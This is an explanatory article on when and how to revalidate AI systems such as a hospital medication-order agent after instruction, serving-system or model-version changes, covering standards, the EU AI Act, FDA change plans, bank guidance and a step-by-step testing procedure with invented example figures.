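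*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) sets out the strict reading, under which a test must start again if anyone changes the software during it, unless engineers can justify why the earlier data remain valid. The resulting claim covers only the tested version running on the test hardware.

The cost of starting again depends on how reliable the system has to be. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, and an advisory annex, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, lists the failure-free demands needed for each. The last column shows how long the hospital would take to collect them at 4,600 orders a fortnight:

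| Level | Allowed probability of failure on demand | Clean demands for 99% confidence | Time at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 460 | 1.4 days |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 4,600 | 2 weeks |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 46,000 | 20 weeks |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 460,000 | Almost 4 years |

The hospital's test of 4,600 orders matches level 2. A level 4 test would take longer than the 21 months between GPT-4.1's release and its planned shutdown.

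### Is a small change a small risk?

The case for a strict rule is that it is hard to know which changes are harmless. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The “Small” Change Fallacy for autonomous system safety*, argue that the amount of code an engineer changes is a poor guide to the risk. A single wrong character can cause a catastrophic failure. Modules also depend on one another, so editing one can change how another behaves. Engineers therefore have to analyse the possible effects of each change, usually from design documents as well as code. The only possible exception Koopman and colleagues allow is a change that has gone through a very rigorous analysis of this kind.

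They criticise the US government's 2016 policy on automated vehicles for this reason. It required an updated safety assessment after significant changes, which implicitly allowed small changes without revalidation. They also argue that a familiar function still needs special attention, because a different team with a different process can build an unsafe version of something that others have built safely many times.

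The argument is even stronger for language models. In a conventional program, an engineer can sometimes show that a change to the page layout cannot affect the dose calculation. A language model has no separate dose calculation, and it takes style instructions and the patient's record in the same input, so a change in style instructions could affect the dose it gives. For example, Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude Code to write less, and weeks of testing missed the resulting drop in quality, which a broader evaluation later showed.

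The practical objection to a strict rule is that it penalises repairs. Suppose the hospital has recorded 46,000 orders without an error when a pharmacist notices that the agent could misread one rare form. An extra instruction would probably prevent the error, but the hospital would lose 20 weeks of evidence by adding it. Managers might leave the known fault in place to keep the record. Frequent updates would also make the higher levels unreachable. A system that gets a security update every month handles about 10,000 orders between updates, so its record could never reach the 46,000 needed for level 3.

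The objection is right about incentives, but that does not make the changed system any safer. The difficulty of gathering new evidence is no reason to assume that it would be favourable. The better answer is to allow the repair without counting the old record as evidence for the changed system. The hospital could add the instruction the same day, have a pharmacist review the orders it affects, and stop claiming level 3 until it has new evidence.

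Daniels and Tudor go further and doubt that even an unchanged program's record can support such claims. They describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would have completed 35,040 hours without a failure by 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. Their warning about rare conditions that a test never includes is fair. It is a reason to choose test cases carefully, including dates and doses at the edge of the permitted range, though a large, representative test still has value.

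### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets a narrower condition for revalidation. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and tools for recruitment or education. Before selling such a system, its maker must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements including risk management, human oversight and accuracy. The Act calls the maker the "provider", even if another company trained the model inside the system.

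According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), the maker has to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The law treats the modified system as a new one.

The definition follows older EU product law, which generally treats a change as substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates or increases a hazard, and calls for new protective measures. Under the European Commission's guide to that law, a maker need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect. This saves a lot of work when an engineer replaces a pump's motor but not its casing. It would save much less for a new model version, because negative flips can appear in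 any type of order, and the maker has to test each type to learn whether the update affected it.

Schnurr uses a retailer's tool for ranking job applicants to show how hard the line is to draw. If the retailer starts using the tool to judge its own staff for promotion, with video analysis and internal data that nobody assessed, the change is probably substantial. Four other changes are less clear:

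- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the tool on the latest 12 months of applications.
- It adjusts the scoring and lowers the cut-off, using settings that the vendor supplies.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and accuracy changes significantly.

The adjusted cut-off closely resembles the hospital's edited instruction, since it can change the risk without any change to code or training data. The replaced model matters most to deployers of language models, and whether it must be validated again depends on which changes were anticipated in the first assessment.

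Schnurr wants official guidance to include criteria and worked examples, and to list the layers where changes occur: the model, the system around it, its safeguards and the people who oversee it. He counts revised system prompts as changes to the system around the model, at least where they unlock new capabilities. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines. Schnurr's paper had input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from clear exemptions, but his examples of unclear cases are convincing regardless.

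The medication-order update introduced 80 new errors, but an assessor who compared only average error rates could conclude that it had improved accuracy and left compliance unaffected. A maker that sets separate limits for critical errors and for errors affecting vulnerable patients would have a much better basis for deciding whether the update affects compliance.

### Who has to reassess, and from when

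The duty can pass from one organisation to another. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that had none, legally becomes its maker. Schnurr gives the example of a company that builds a tool for filtering job applicants on a general-purpose chat system. By the same reasoning, a hospital that built a medication checker on a general model could become responsible for the conformity assessment if the checker counts as a high-risk medical device.

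Updates would then be a particular problem for the hospital. A general-purpose system usually has no conformity assessment of its own, so the hospital has no assessed baseline for judging the next version and has to create one for its own use.

The European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU said it did this because technical standards were late and national authorities were set up late. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where existing product law protects people well enough to limit some of the Act's requirements.

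A maker that lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a system before a cut-off date can also keep supplying the same type without meeting the new requirements, until there is "any significant change to the design". This wording differs from "substantial modification", and the amendment's introductory text does not explain whether a new model version counts as a significant change.

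The exemption gives makers a reason to avoid updates, including useful ones. But products built on a commercial language model may not keep it for long. When the provider retires the model, the maker has to install another, and would struggle to argue that replacing the component that makes the decisions leaves the design unchanged.

### Bank guidance after SR 11-7

US banks have managed the risk of faulty models for much longer. From 2011 their main reference was SR 11-7, a supervisory letter under which they were to review models at least once a year and validate material changes. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced it on 17 April 2026.

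The new guidance has no fixed trigger. The timing of validation depends on factors including the model's purpose, its method, the limits of its data and the "frequency and scope of model changes". Banks generally validate a model before first use, but in urgent cases they may use it earlier if they limit its use or monitor it more closely. This resembles the hospital's option of repairing the agent immediately while a pharmacist reviews the affected orders.

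Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act on unsafe practices or broken laws. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because those models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that predicts loan defaults, but not a language-model agent that reads loan applications. The reason for the exclusion is odd, since rapid change makes a rule on revalidation more necessary. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version of the guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announces a future request for information on banks' use of such systems.

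The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", a term from an executive order, and says the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems. The OCC tells examiners to consider the consequences of a failure before a system's technical sophistication, so a simple agent that can start payments may deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

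Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a framework that sets no requirements for banks. Under the framework, a bank may assess each use before deployment and again "when material changes occur", and may adapt its checks to how often a supplier updates the model. The clearest triggers concern privacy, which a bank may revisit when the model, provider, data or purpose changes.

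### Changes approved in advance

Under both the strict rule and the significance test, a change is considered only when somebody wants to make it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review changes to medical devices earlier. Normally, the maker of an authorised device must file a new submission before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has also allowed a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the planned changes and the tests they must pass, and the maker can then make those changes without another submission.

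In guidance that it finalised for AI devices in December 2024, the FDA recommends three parts. Suppose that a company sells the medication-order agent as a medical device and wants to revise its instructions every quarter to cover newly approved drugs. With invented details, its plan might contain:

| Part of the plan | What it does | Medication-order agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Specifies each planned change and its limits | Add instructions for new drugs, but no new patient groups |
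| Modification protocol | Sets out the data, methods, pass marks and release procedure | Run 10,000 saved orders and 500 for the new drugs, and release only if nuisance errors stay below 2.3% and there are no critical errors |
| Impact assessment | Weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined | Compare missed interactions and false flags before and after, and check whether a year of small edits adds up to a large one |

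If a revision fails the protocol, the company can't release it under the plan. The third part matters because an edit that is harmless alone can be harmful after several others. A rule that applies a significance test to each change separately would allow such a series.

The FDA has illustrated the limits of a plan for software changes with a hypothetical intensive care monitor that raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided that it detects at least as many real emergencies as before. If the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead and the maker wants to advertise this, the maker needs a new review, because the plan covered only improvements in detection.

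The EU has a similar route. A change counts as a substantial modification only if it was unplanned, so a maker can keep a change out of that category by including it in the first assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act expressly exempts changes that the maker determined in advance and documented. An agent with a growing written memory might qualify, but only while its behaviour stays within the limits the maker assessed. Schnurr points out that makers can therefore choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but saves work later.

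Advance approval is the best of these approaches for changes that the maker controls, because somebody has to choose the tests before seeing the results. It works poorly for a new model version from an outside provider, because the company selling the agent can't describe what the provider will change. A plan to install whatever comes next would be very unlikely to meet the FDA's call for specific modifications. The seller could still write the acceptance test in advance, which would save time even if the regulator then required a new submission.

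A planned update can also harm a system that the plan doesn't cover. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first gives each patient a risk score before surgery. The second uses this score to suggest how much anaesthetic to give, and the third uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The fourth relies partly on the third's output to help manage beds and discharges.

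The vendor of the risk score then recalibrates it on newer patients, under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for the elderly. But the alarm system was tuned to the old scores. Suppose, for illustration, that it sets a tight threshold for patients scored above 10%, and the update moves a group of elderly patients from 12% to 8%. Even if 8% is the better estimate, those patients now get a looser threshold that nobody has tested on them. Neither system has had a substantial modification on its own, yet the ward may have become more dangerous. The hospital is best placed to notice, because only it sees all four systems working together.

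### Rules and promises for the companies that train models

Other rules apply to providers of the most capable models. These rules are meant to prevent catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons built with a model's help, so they involve different tests from a hospital's.

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on models that could pose systemic risks. A company that signs it agrees to update a model's safety report when it has reason to believe its earlier case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Further training or access to new tools can be such a reason, so the code covers some changes that don't alter the weights. The most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed.

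California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, has a simpler trigger than the rules above, since a developer must publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law leaves developers to decide which changes are substantial enough to require a report, but large developers must explain how they decide this in a published safety framework, which they must review every year.

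Some developers have drawn it with numbers. They used effective compute, which is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The table shows what earlier versions of three frameworks committed the companies to:

| Framework | What led to a new assessment |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Aim to evaluate after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
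| Anthropic, October 2024 | A fourfold rise in effective compute in risk-relevant areas, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model, or a significant change in deployment that makes the earlier reports no longer applicable |

OpenAI's version largely exempted incremental updates and smaller models derived from larger ones, unless they showed an unexpectedly large gain in capability. It set no fixed interval for revalidation. It counted letting customers fine-tune a model as a change in deployment, and such a change can matter as much as new weights.

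An update released after four months of fine-tuning, with twice the effective compute of the last assessed model, would have reached Google DeepMind's interval but neither of Anthropic's thresholds. Under OpenAI's framework, whether it needed a new assessment would have depended on judgement. Outsiders can check a number more easily than a judgement, but the number measures how much the developer has put into a model, and a model could gain a dangerous ability below the threshold.

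All three frameworks concerned gains in capability, but a hospital mostly has to worry about losses. None of them would require a new assessment if an update made a model slightly worse at reading children's doses. Developers often revise these documents, so a deployer should check the current text before relying on a commitment in it.

### The same three changes under each rule

For the medication-order agent, or a similar agent in a bank, the rules lead to these results:

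| Rule | Edited instruction | New serving system | New model version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proven in use", read strictly | Restart, unless engineers can justify keeping the record | Restart, because the hardware is different | Restart |
| EU AI Act, once in force | New assessment if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Same condition | Same condition, and more likely to be met |
| US bank guidance, April 2026 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
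| US bank examiners' framework, November 2026 | Optional reassessment if material | Optional reassessment if material | Optional reassessment if material |
| FDA change plan | No new submission if the plan covers it and it passes | Same condition | Same condition, but hard to describe in advance |
| SB 53 | No report | No report | Report by the provider if the model is new or substantially modified |

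The entries for the AI Act and the FDA depend on how a regulator would judge the details. An instruction to shorten explanations would probably not count as substantial if it affected only style, but it could affect compliance if it led the agent to omit warnings. The maker would have to test the edit to find out whether it did. Even under rules that exempt insignificant changes, makers therefore need to test every change, at least briefly.

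The table also assumes that the responsible organisation knows about the change. It knows about an edited instruction because its own staff made the edit. It usually knows about a new model version if it uses a fixed name, but it may not if it uses an alias. It will probably never hear about the new serving system. In that case the strict rule is no better than the others, because the hospital will keep adding clean orders to a count that should have gone back to zero.

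Schnurr notes that companies often test an updated model by sending it requests from randomly selected users of an existing product. Some ask users to opt in first. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, and it is unclear whether many of these trials are exempt. If a hospital's orders were part of such a trial, its records could mix the results of two versions of the model under one name.

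One remedy is to make suppliers share information. The AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. A hospital or software company could use such an agreement to demand notice when a supplier changes chips or numerical precision, or points an existing model name to a different model. A small customer may have little power to get these terms from a large provider, and a provider can't report a fault it hasn't found.

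The other remedy is to let a change in a system's results trigger revalidation. Zhou argues that a significant shift in a regulated product's behaviour may require its maker to reassess the product, or even to notify the regulator, whatever caused the shift. The Federal Reserve takes a similar approach to models that banks buy from vendors. A bank may never see the vendor's code or data, so it should keep comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes, and consider adjusting or rebuilding the model if its performance departs meaningfully from expectations. The AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on planning this monitoring.

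Monitoring can reveal a change that nobody announced, but it is poor at catching rare errors. Suppose that a new serving system raises the agent's critical-error rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and that pharmacists closely review a random 5% of orders, or 230 a fortnight. The agent would then make between four and five critical errors a fortnight on average, but the chance that the pharmacists see at least one in the first fortnight is 1 − 0.999^230, or about 21%.

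## Revalidating a model after a version change, step by step

Monitoring alone could miss a rise in critical errors for weeks, so the hospital needs to test a new model version before relying on it. No single published procedure covers the whole process, so these seven steps combine recommendations from several sources. The hospital's figures are calculated from invented test results and are not recommendations from those sources.

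### Step 1: Record what changed

The hospital starts by writing down the old and new configurations in full. Abraham and Bucknall sort changes into a model layer (the weights and their precision), a system layer (including instructions, filters, search, tools and routing) and a surface layer (such as differences between a provider's chat product and its API). Staff often rewrite the instructions when they switch versions. If errors then rise, they can't tell which change was responsible, so they should test the new version with the old instructions first.

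*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), written for industrial plants, recommends logging the model identifier with every decision. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends recording everything the model depends on, so that engineers can restore the whole configuration.

Next, the hospital goes through its safety argument, the written case that the agent is safe enough to use, and marks each claim that depended on the old version:

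| Claim | Must the hospital check it again? |
|---|---|
| The error rate is 2% | Yes |
| The critical-error rate is at most 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| The dose check blocks 90% of the dangerous orders that the agent passes | Yes, because the new version may make different mistakes |
| Pharmacists catch 80% of the agent's errors | Yes, because they learned where the old version fails |
| The record system can read the agent's output | Yes, because the format may change |
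| The drug database is up to date | No |

The agent may also use the model several times for one order, for example to read the order, word a database search and write an explanation. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends revalidating each of these uses separately.

A provider's own safety results seldom fill the gaps. Abraham and Bucknall note that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without saying which dated version it tested. A customer using gpt-5-2025-08-07 can't tell whether the results apply to it.

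### Step 2: Run both versions on the same cases

The hospital runs both versions on its 10,000 marked orders, with the same database and instructions. It can't test only the orders where the update is most likely to introduce errors, because Sheng and Lu found no signal that reliably identifies them.

A program can check the output format first. The control tutorial considers a broken format more likely than worse reasoning, and a broken format is also easier to detect. The tutorial also recommends judging answers by whether they pass a validity check rather than by how closely the wording matches. If the versions differ in their decision or stated reason on 3% of the 10,000 orders, pharmacists have 300 to review. At five minutes each, that takes 25 hours, compared with 833 hours for all the orders.

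In the earlier comparison, the new version fixed 130 errors and introduced 80. McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the difference:

statistic = (fixed − broken)² / (fixed + broken) = (130 − 80)² / (130 + 80) = 11.9

If the two versions were equally good, each changed order would be as likely to be a fix as a new error. The statistic would then exceed 3.84 in 5% of comparisons and reach 11.9 in only about one in 1,800, so the improvement in the total is very unlikely to be luck.

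Testing both versions on the same orders makes the test more sensitive. If the hospital had tested each version on a different set of 10,000 orders and found the same totals, the equivalent statistic would be only about 7.3, because one set might have been harder than the other. With only 1,000 shared orders and the same rates, the hospital would expect 13 fixes and 8 new errors, which give a statistic of 1.2. It needs about 6,600 shared orders for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of this size.

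But McNemar's test treats all errors as equally harmful. If the new errors are on average more than 1.6 times as harmful as the ones the version fixed (130/80), the update does more harm than good. The hospital should therefore sort the changed orders by type:

| Type of error | Fixed | Broken | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless flag | 120 | 40 | 40, an improvement |
| Missed drug interaction | 10 | 40 | 18, a decline |
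| Total | 130 | 80 | 11.9, an improvement |

With these invented figures, the new version wastes less of the pharmacists' time but misses 30 more interactions. RADE, by Abbas and colleagues, proposes a drift statistic, the share of decisions that changed. It has a similar limitation because it counts fixes and new errors alike. Here it is 210/10,000, or 2.1%, if every fix and new error changed the decision.

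Chishti and colleagues propose that deployers set separate limits for each category in advance, in a "production contract". Their example for a programming assistant requires more than 95% of database code to pass its tests, all structured output to have a valid format, and no code to fail a security test. A "compatibility gate" then sends the update for review if any category misses its limit, whatever the average. This is the right way to handle the missed interactions. But Chishti and colleagues admit that they chose their limits by intuition, and how strict a limit of zero is depends on the test. If 50 security tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%.

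### Step 3: Repeat the runs

Some of the 210 changed orders will have changed by chance. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question are enough for a reliability of 0.90, which measures how closely the scores from one set of runs would match those from another. But reliability was high partly because the models were always right or always wrong on many questions. Three runs can't show whether an agent handles a particular order reliably, since an agent that gets it right 70% of the time will get it right three times in a row about a third of the time.

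The hospital could run each version three more times on the 300 changed orders, and on 300 randomly chosen unchanged ones because single runs also miss real changes. It should judge the orders by the new runs only. It selected the changed orders because their answers differed between the first runs, so counting those runs would exaggerate the change.

Choosing test cases by the old version's results causes a similar bias. In the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, Cacioli found that the new version was reliably worse on 105 of the 187 questions that the old version got right at least 80% of the time, and reliably better on none. Among the 454 questions that the old version got right at most 20% of the time, the new version was better on 163 and worse on none. Much of this is unavoidable, because scores near either end of the scale have little room to move except toward the middle. A test made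 up of the old version's successes will therefore make almost any update look harmful, and one made up of its failures will make almost any update look good. To avoid this bias, the hospital's main test needs randomly chosen orders.

The most dangerous situations should get many more runs. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, calculates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points in one scenario takes about 100 runs, if the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. He recommends a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few runs to show a pass or a fail. Sequential testing, which checks the evidence as runs accumulate and stops once it is strong enough, cut the number of runs by 78% in his experiments.

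### Step 4: Add fresh cases

Zhou recommends a frozen regression suite, a fixed set of cases that covers the product's main tasks and its past failures. The developer reruns it whenever the model, the instructions, the search method or a large part of the document collection changes. The wording of the answers may change, but they must still meet the same requirements.

A frozen test suite allows fair comparisons over time, but it becomes less informative as staff get to know it. Suppose engineers try 20 equally good wordings of the instructions, and each one's error count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 12. The wording with the fewest errors will then show about 22 fewer than its expected count. The suite also lacks orders for drugs released after the hospital assembled it.

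Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend testing each update on both a frozen suite and a fresh set of cases. A sample of 1,500 recent orders has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a failure that affects 1 order in 500. The hospital can run both versions on these orders and have pharmacists review the 45 or so where the answers differ. The pharmacists should also check perhaps 200 where the versions agree, because both may be wrong. The hospital then adds any new kind of failure to the frozen suite for the next update.

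### Step 5: Test critical errors separately

For severe harms, Abbas and colleagues recommend fixed limits that no improvement elsewhere can offset. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 orders without a severe harm at 99% confidence, or 3,000 at 95%. A limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many.

The old version's clean record reduces these numbers only if the hospital has strong reasons to think the new version is no worse. But the hospital can reuse the same orders. Pharmacists have already established that none of the old version's 4,600 answers was a critical error, so they need to review only the new version's answers that differ. If 3% differ, they would review 138 orders in about 12 hours, while 4,600 new orders would take 383 hours.

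This shortcut works only if the orders match the hospital's current order mix and dose rules, and nobody has used them to adjust the agent. It also repeats any mistakes the pharmacists made the first time. If the new version makes a critical error and engineers rewrite the instructions to correct it, the hospital needs new orders for the next test.

Abbas and colleagues add that the limits should hold for each affected group, not just on average, which is much harder to show. If 2% of orders are for newborns, the 4,600 include only 92 newborn orders. Even if all 92 are free of errors, the hospital can conclude with 99% confidence only that the error rate for newborns is below 1 in 20. Collecting 4,600 newborn orders would take almost two years, longer than many model versions stay available. A pharmacist should keep checking every newborn order, however well the agent does overall.

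### What to log about each failure

When a failure occurs, the hospital needs to record its type. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that accepts a self-driving car's plan or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. They calculated how many further correct decisions an assessor needs to see after one failure to regain 95% confidence in the monitor.

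As long as the monitor had no failures, it made no difference whether the log could distinguish the two types of failure. After one failure, an assessor who knew its type needed up to about a thousand times as many correct decisions as one who knew only that something had failed. Under weaker starting assumptions, no number was enough. Both assessors used worst-case methods, so a cautious calculation did not make up for not knowing the type.

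A log that records only "failure", without the type of error, can make the conclusion about a monitor's reliability dangerously optimistic. A very reliable monitor might almost never make a particular type of error, so an error of that type is strong evidence that the monitor isn't very reliable. When the type is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible type and using the worst one.

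For each order, the hospital should therefore log the full configuration, the input the agent received, the ward and type of order, the agent's decision and the correct one. For each error, it should also log whether the agent missed a danger or raised a needless flag, and how serious the error was. If a pharmacist changes a flagged order and the patient does well, that doesn't show the flag was necessary, so someone has to judge the original order.

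### Step 6: Run the versions side by side, then release in stages

In a shadow deployment, the new version processes live orders while the old version still makes the decisions, and engineers block the new one from writing to patients' records. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes experiments with robot software upgrades in which shadow deployment revealed an average of 17 departures from policy and 8 cases of unstable retrying per run that isolated tests had missed. The isolated tests caught other faults, such as a reduced ability to recover from errors, just as well as shadow deployment did, so the two methods complement each other.

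Running the new version in shadow mode for two weeks gives the hospital 4,600 new orders answered by both versions. Reviewing the 3% where the answers differ takes about 12 hours. The shadow run doesn't show how pharmacists will react to the new version, because they don't yet see its answers.

The next step is a canary release, in which the new version handles a small share of real work. For changes to instructions, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending the new version 5% to 10% of requests for 24 to 48 hours. At the hospital, 10% for two days is only about 66 orders. A version that made a critical error on 1 order in 100 would have about a 50% chance of making none in those 66, so a release this short can reveal a broken connection but can't reliably reveal a dangerous error rate.

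The limits for going back to the old version need the same scrutiny. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that there has been little formal study of canary releases for models when the incoming data are also changing, and treats the limits as something to test. The hospital should randomly assign orders to the two versions over the same days, because this week's orders may be harder than last week's. Suppose it gives the new version 460 orders in two weeks, expects about 7 errors, and decides to go back if there are 14. It would go back needlessly about once in 90 releases, but would catch a doubling of the error rate only about half the time. For critical errors, the hospital should go back after the first one.

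Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, describe a way to decide how fast to expand a system's use. An assessor starts with some confidence that the system is safe and allows a little use, and each period without an accident then justifies a longer one. In an example from Strigini's *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, a year without an accident for one self-driving car may justify five more vehicle-years. If those are also accident-free, the total of six may justify another 30.

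In the simplest version, P is the assessor's starting confidence that the system has no dangerous faults at all. After a clean record of any length, the lowest possible confidence in a further clean period k times as long is:

confidence = [P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

Here x is the chance that a faulty system would have produced the clean record so far. The assessor doesn't know x, so they use the value that gives the lowest confidence, which corresponds to a fault just rare enough to have stayed hidden. With P = 0.9 and k = 5, x is about 0.69 and the confidence is 94%.

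Bishop and colleagues also calculate the starting confidence needed for 95% confidence in the next period. After 4,600 clean orders, their figures give the hospital these allowances:

| Starting confidence (P) | Next period, compared with the record so far | Orders allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2 times as long | 920 |
| 0.72 | 0.5 times as long | 2,300 |
| 0.82 | Equally long | 4,600 |
| 0.92 | 5 times as long | 23,000 |

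An allowance of 920 orders lasts four weeks if the new version handles 10% of orders, but less than three days if it handles them all. Expanding the new version's use slowly therefore gives the hospital more time to notice a problem.

Justifying the value of P is the hard part. Bishop and colleagues think a high value is plausible for a simple safety monitor but not for a complex system that relies on machine learning. For such systems they suggest a weaker claim, that the failure rate is too low to matter over the period in question. Even for this claim, a P of 0.92 would be hard to defend for a language model. The method also assumes that the system doesn't change, and a single accident removes all the confidence built up so far.

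Philip Koopman objects to the whole approach in a recorded *SCSC Talk* (2022). He argues that bootstrapping from accident-free testing exposes the public to undue risk, even if the system is initially believed to be "probably perfect", and that phased releases of updates have the same problem. He would expand use based on the safety case, not the test record alone. The objection is serious because the people in the first stage bear the harm if the initial belief is wrong. The hospital can avoid much of this risk by building its first clean record in shadow mode. It should then have a pharmacist check every order the new version passes in the first live stage.

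### Step 7: Retrain the staff who supervise the agent

In the earlier example, the update raised the number of errors that reached patients from 40 to 86, because pharmacists caught only 10% of the 80 new errors. If training pharmacists raised that share to 50%, 54 errors would reach patients. They would have to catch about two thirds of the new errors to bring the total back to 40.

The orders that changed in Step 2 are good training material. The hospital can show pharmacists some of the new errors, then mix others into a set of ordinary orders and measure how many the pharmacists catch. The training should include senior staff, since Abbas and colleagues cite research showing that both experts and novices rely too much on automated suggestions. Pharmacists also need to know the date of the switch and, during a staged release, which version handled each order.

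### How much testing each type of change needs

The hospital doesn't need all seven steps for every change. The minimums below are a proposal based on how far each type of change can spread, not a published standard:

| Change | Least testing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Frozen suite with old and new wording, repeated runs of high-risk scenarios, short staged release | A better answer to one type of order may come with a worse answer to another |
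| Tool or database | Checks of units and format, then every test order that uses the tool | Most faults affect only those orders, but a wrong unit can kill |
| Memory | Frozen copy of the new memory, run on the frozen suite plus privacy and safety cases | A bad note can affect every agent that shares the memory |
| Serving system or numerical precision | Repeated runs on random orders and on all high-risk scenarios | A tiny average loss may fall mostly on rare, serious cases |
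| Fine-tuning | All seven steps | Training can erase skills unrelated to its purpose |
| New model version | All seven steps | Any answer can change |

The experiments in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* support the first row, since well-meant additions to instructions changed format compliance, use of sources and instruction-following in different directions. Abbas and colleagues apply the point about rare, serious cases to quantization and other ways of speeding up a model. If any of the smaller tests shows an unexplained change, the hospital should run the full procedure.

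### Costs

The full procedure for a new version takes roughly 38,000 extra agent runs if the hospital includes 20 high-risk scenarios with 100 runs each. Pharmacists spend about 70 hours on reviews if they can reuse the 4,600 marked orders for the critical-error test, or about 440 hours if they need new ones.

The cost of a run varies widely. Bhardwaj estimates $5 to $15 for each run of a complex agent on a leading model, so checking 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. But his own 7,605 experimental runs cost $227, or about 3 cents each. The hospital would pay about $1,100 for its runs at 3 cents each, or about $190,000 at $5. He also suggests analysing recorded runs to save money, but recordings of the old version can't show how the new one behaves.

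### When the provider withdraws the old version

According to *AI Assurance*, providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions for customer-service staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint has had to replace a model like this about once a year.

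The team used the old model's performance as the minimum standard and compared 11 candidates with it. They rejected two that couldn't keep to the required output format, three that they couldn't confidently call more accurate, and one that was too slow. They chose Qwen3-32B for most work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for tasks involving files. The old instructions worked surprisingly well with the new models, and rewriting them, by hand or automatically, didn't clearly improve the results.

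To save time, another language model graded most of the answers. Three people first graded 146 answers together to find out how often the automatic grader was wrong. On Verint's own questions, the grader accepted about 90% of correct answers but also 38% of wrong ones. A simplified version of their correction is:

true share correct = (share accepted − 0.38) / (0.90 − 0.38)

If the grader accepts 85% of a model's answers, about 90% of all its answers are correct. Casey and colleagues' full method also accounts for the small number of human grades. This is a sensible way to compare averages, but a grader that accepts more than a third of wrong answers cannot replace a pharmacist in a search for critical errors.

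Before the provider switches off the old version, the hospital should run it several times on all its test orders and on recent live orders, and save the answers. After the shutdown, those answers are the only basis for a paired comparison. The hospital will also be unable to return to the old version, so it should finish the staged release before the shutdown date. With 60 days' notice, that means starting within days of the announcement.

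If another host still offers the old version, moving there can delay the switch to a new model. Checking that host's serving system takes much less work than testing a new model.

If the hospital can't finish the tests before the deadline, it can use the new version only for advice while pharmacists check every order themselves. At five minutes an order, this would take almost five full-time pharmacists. A cheaper plan is to keep a second model tested and ready, preferably from a different provider, so that the hospital still has a tested model if one company retires its own.
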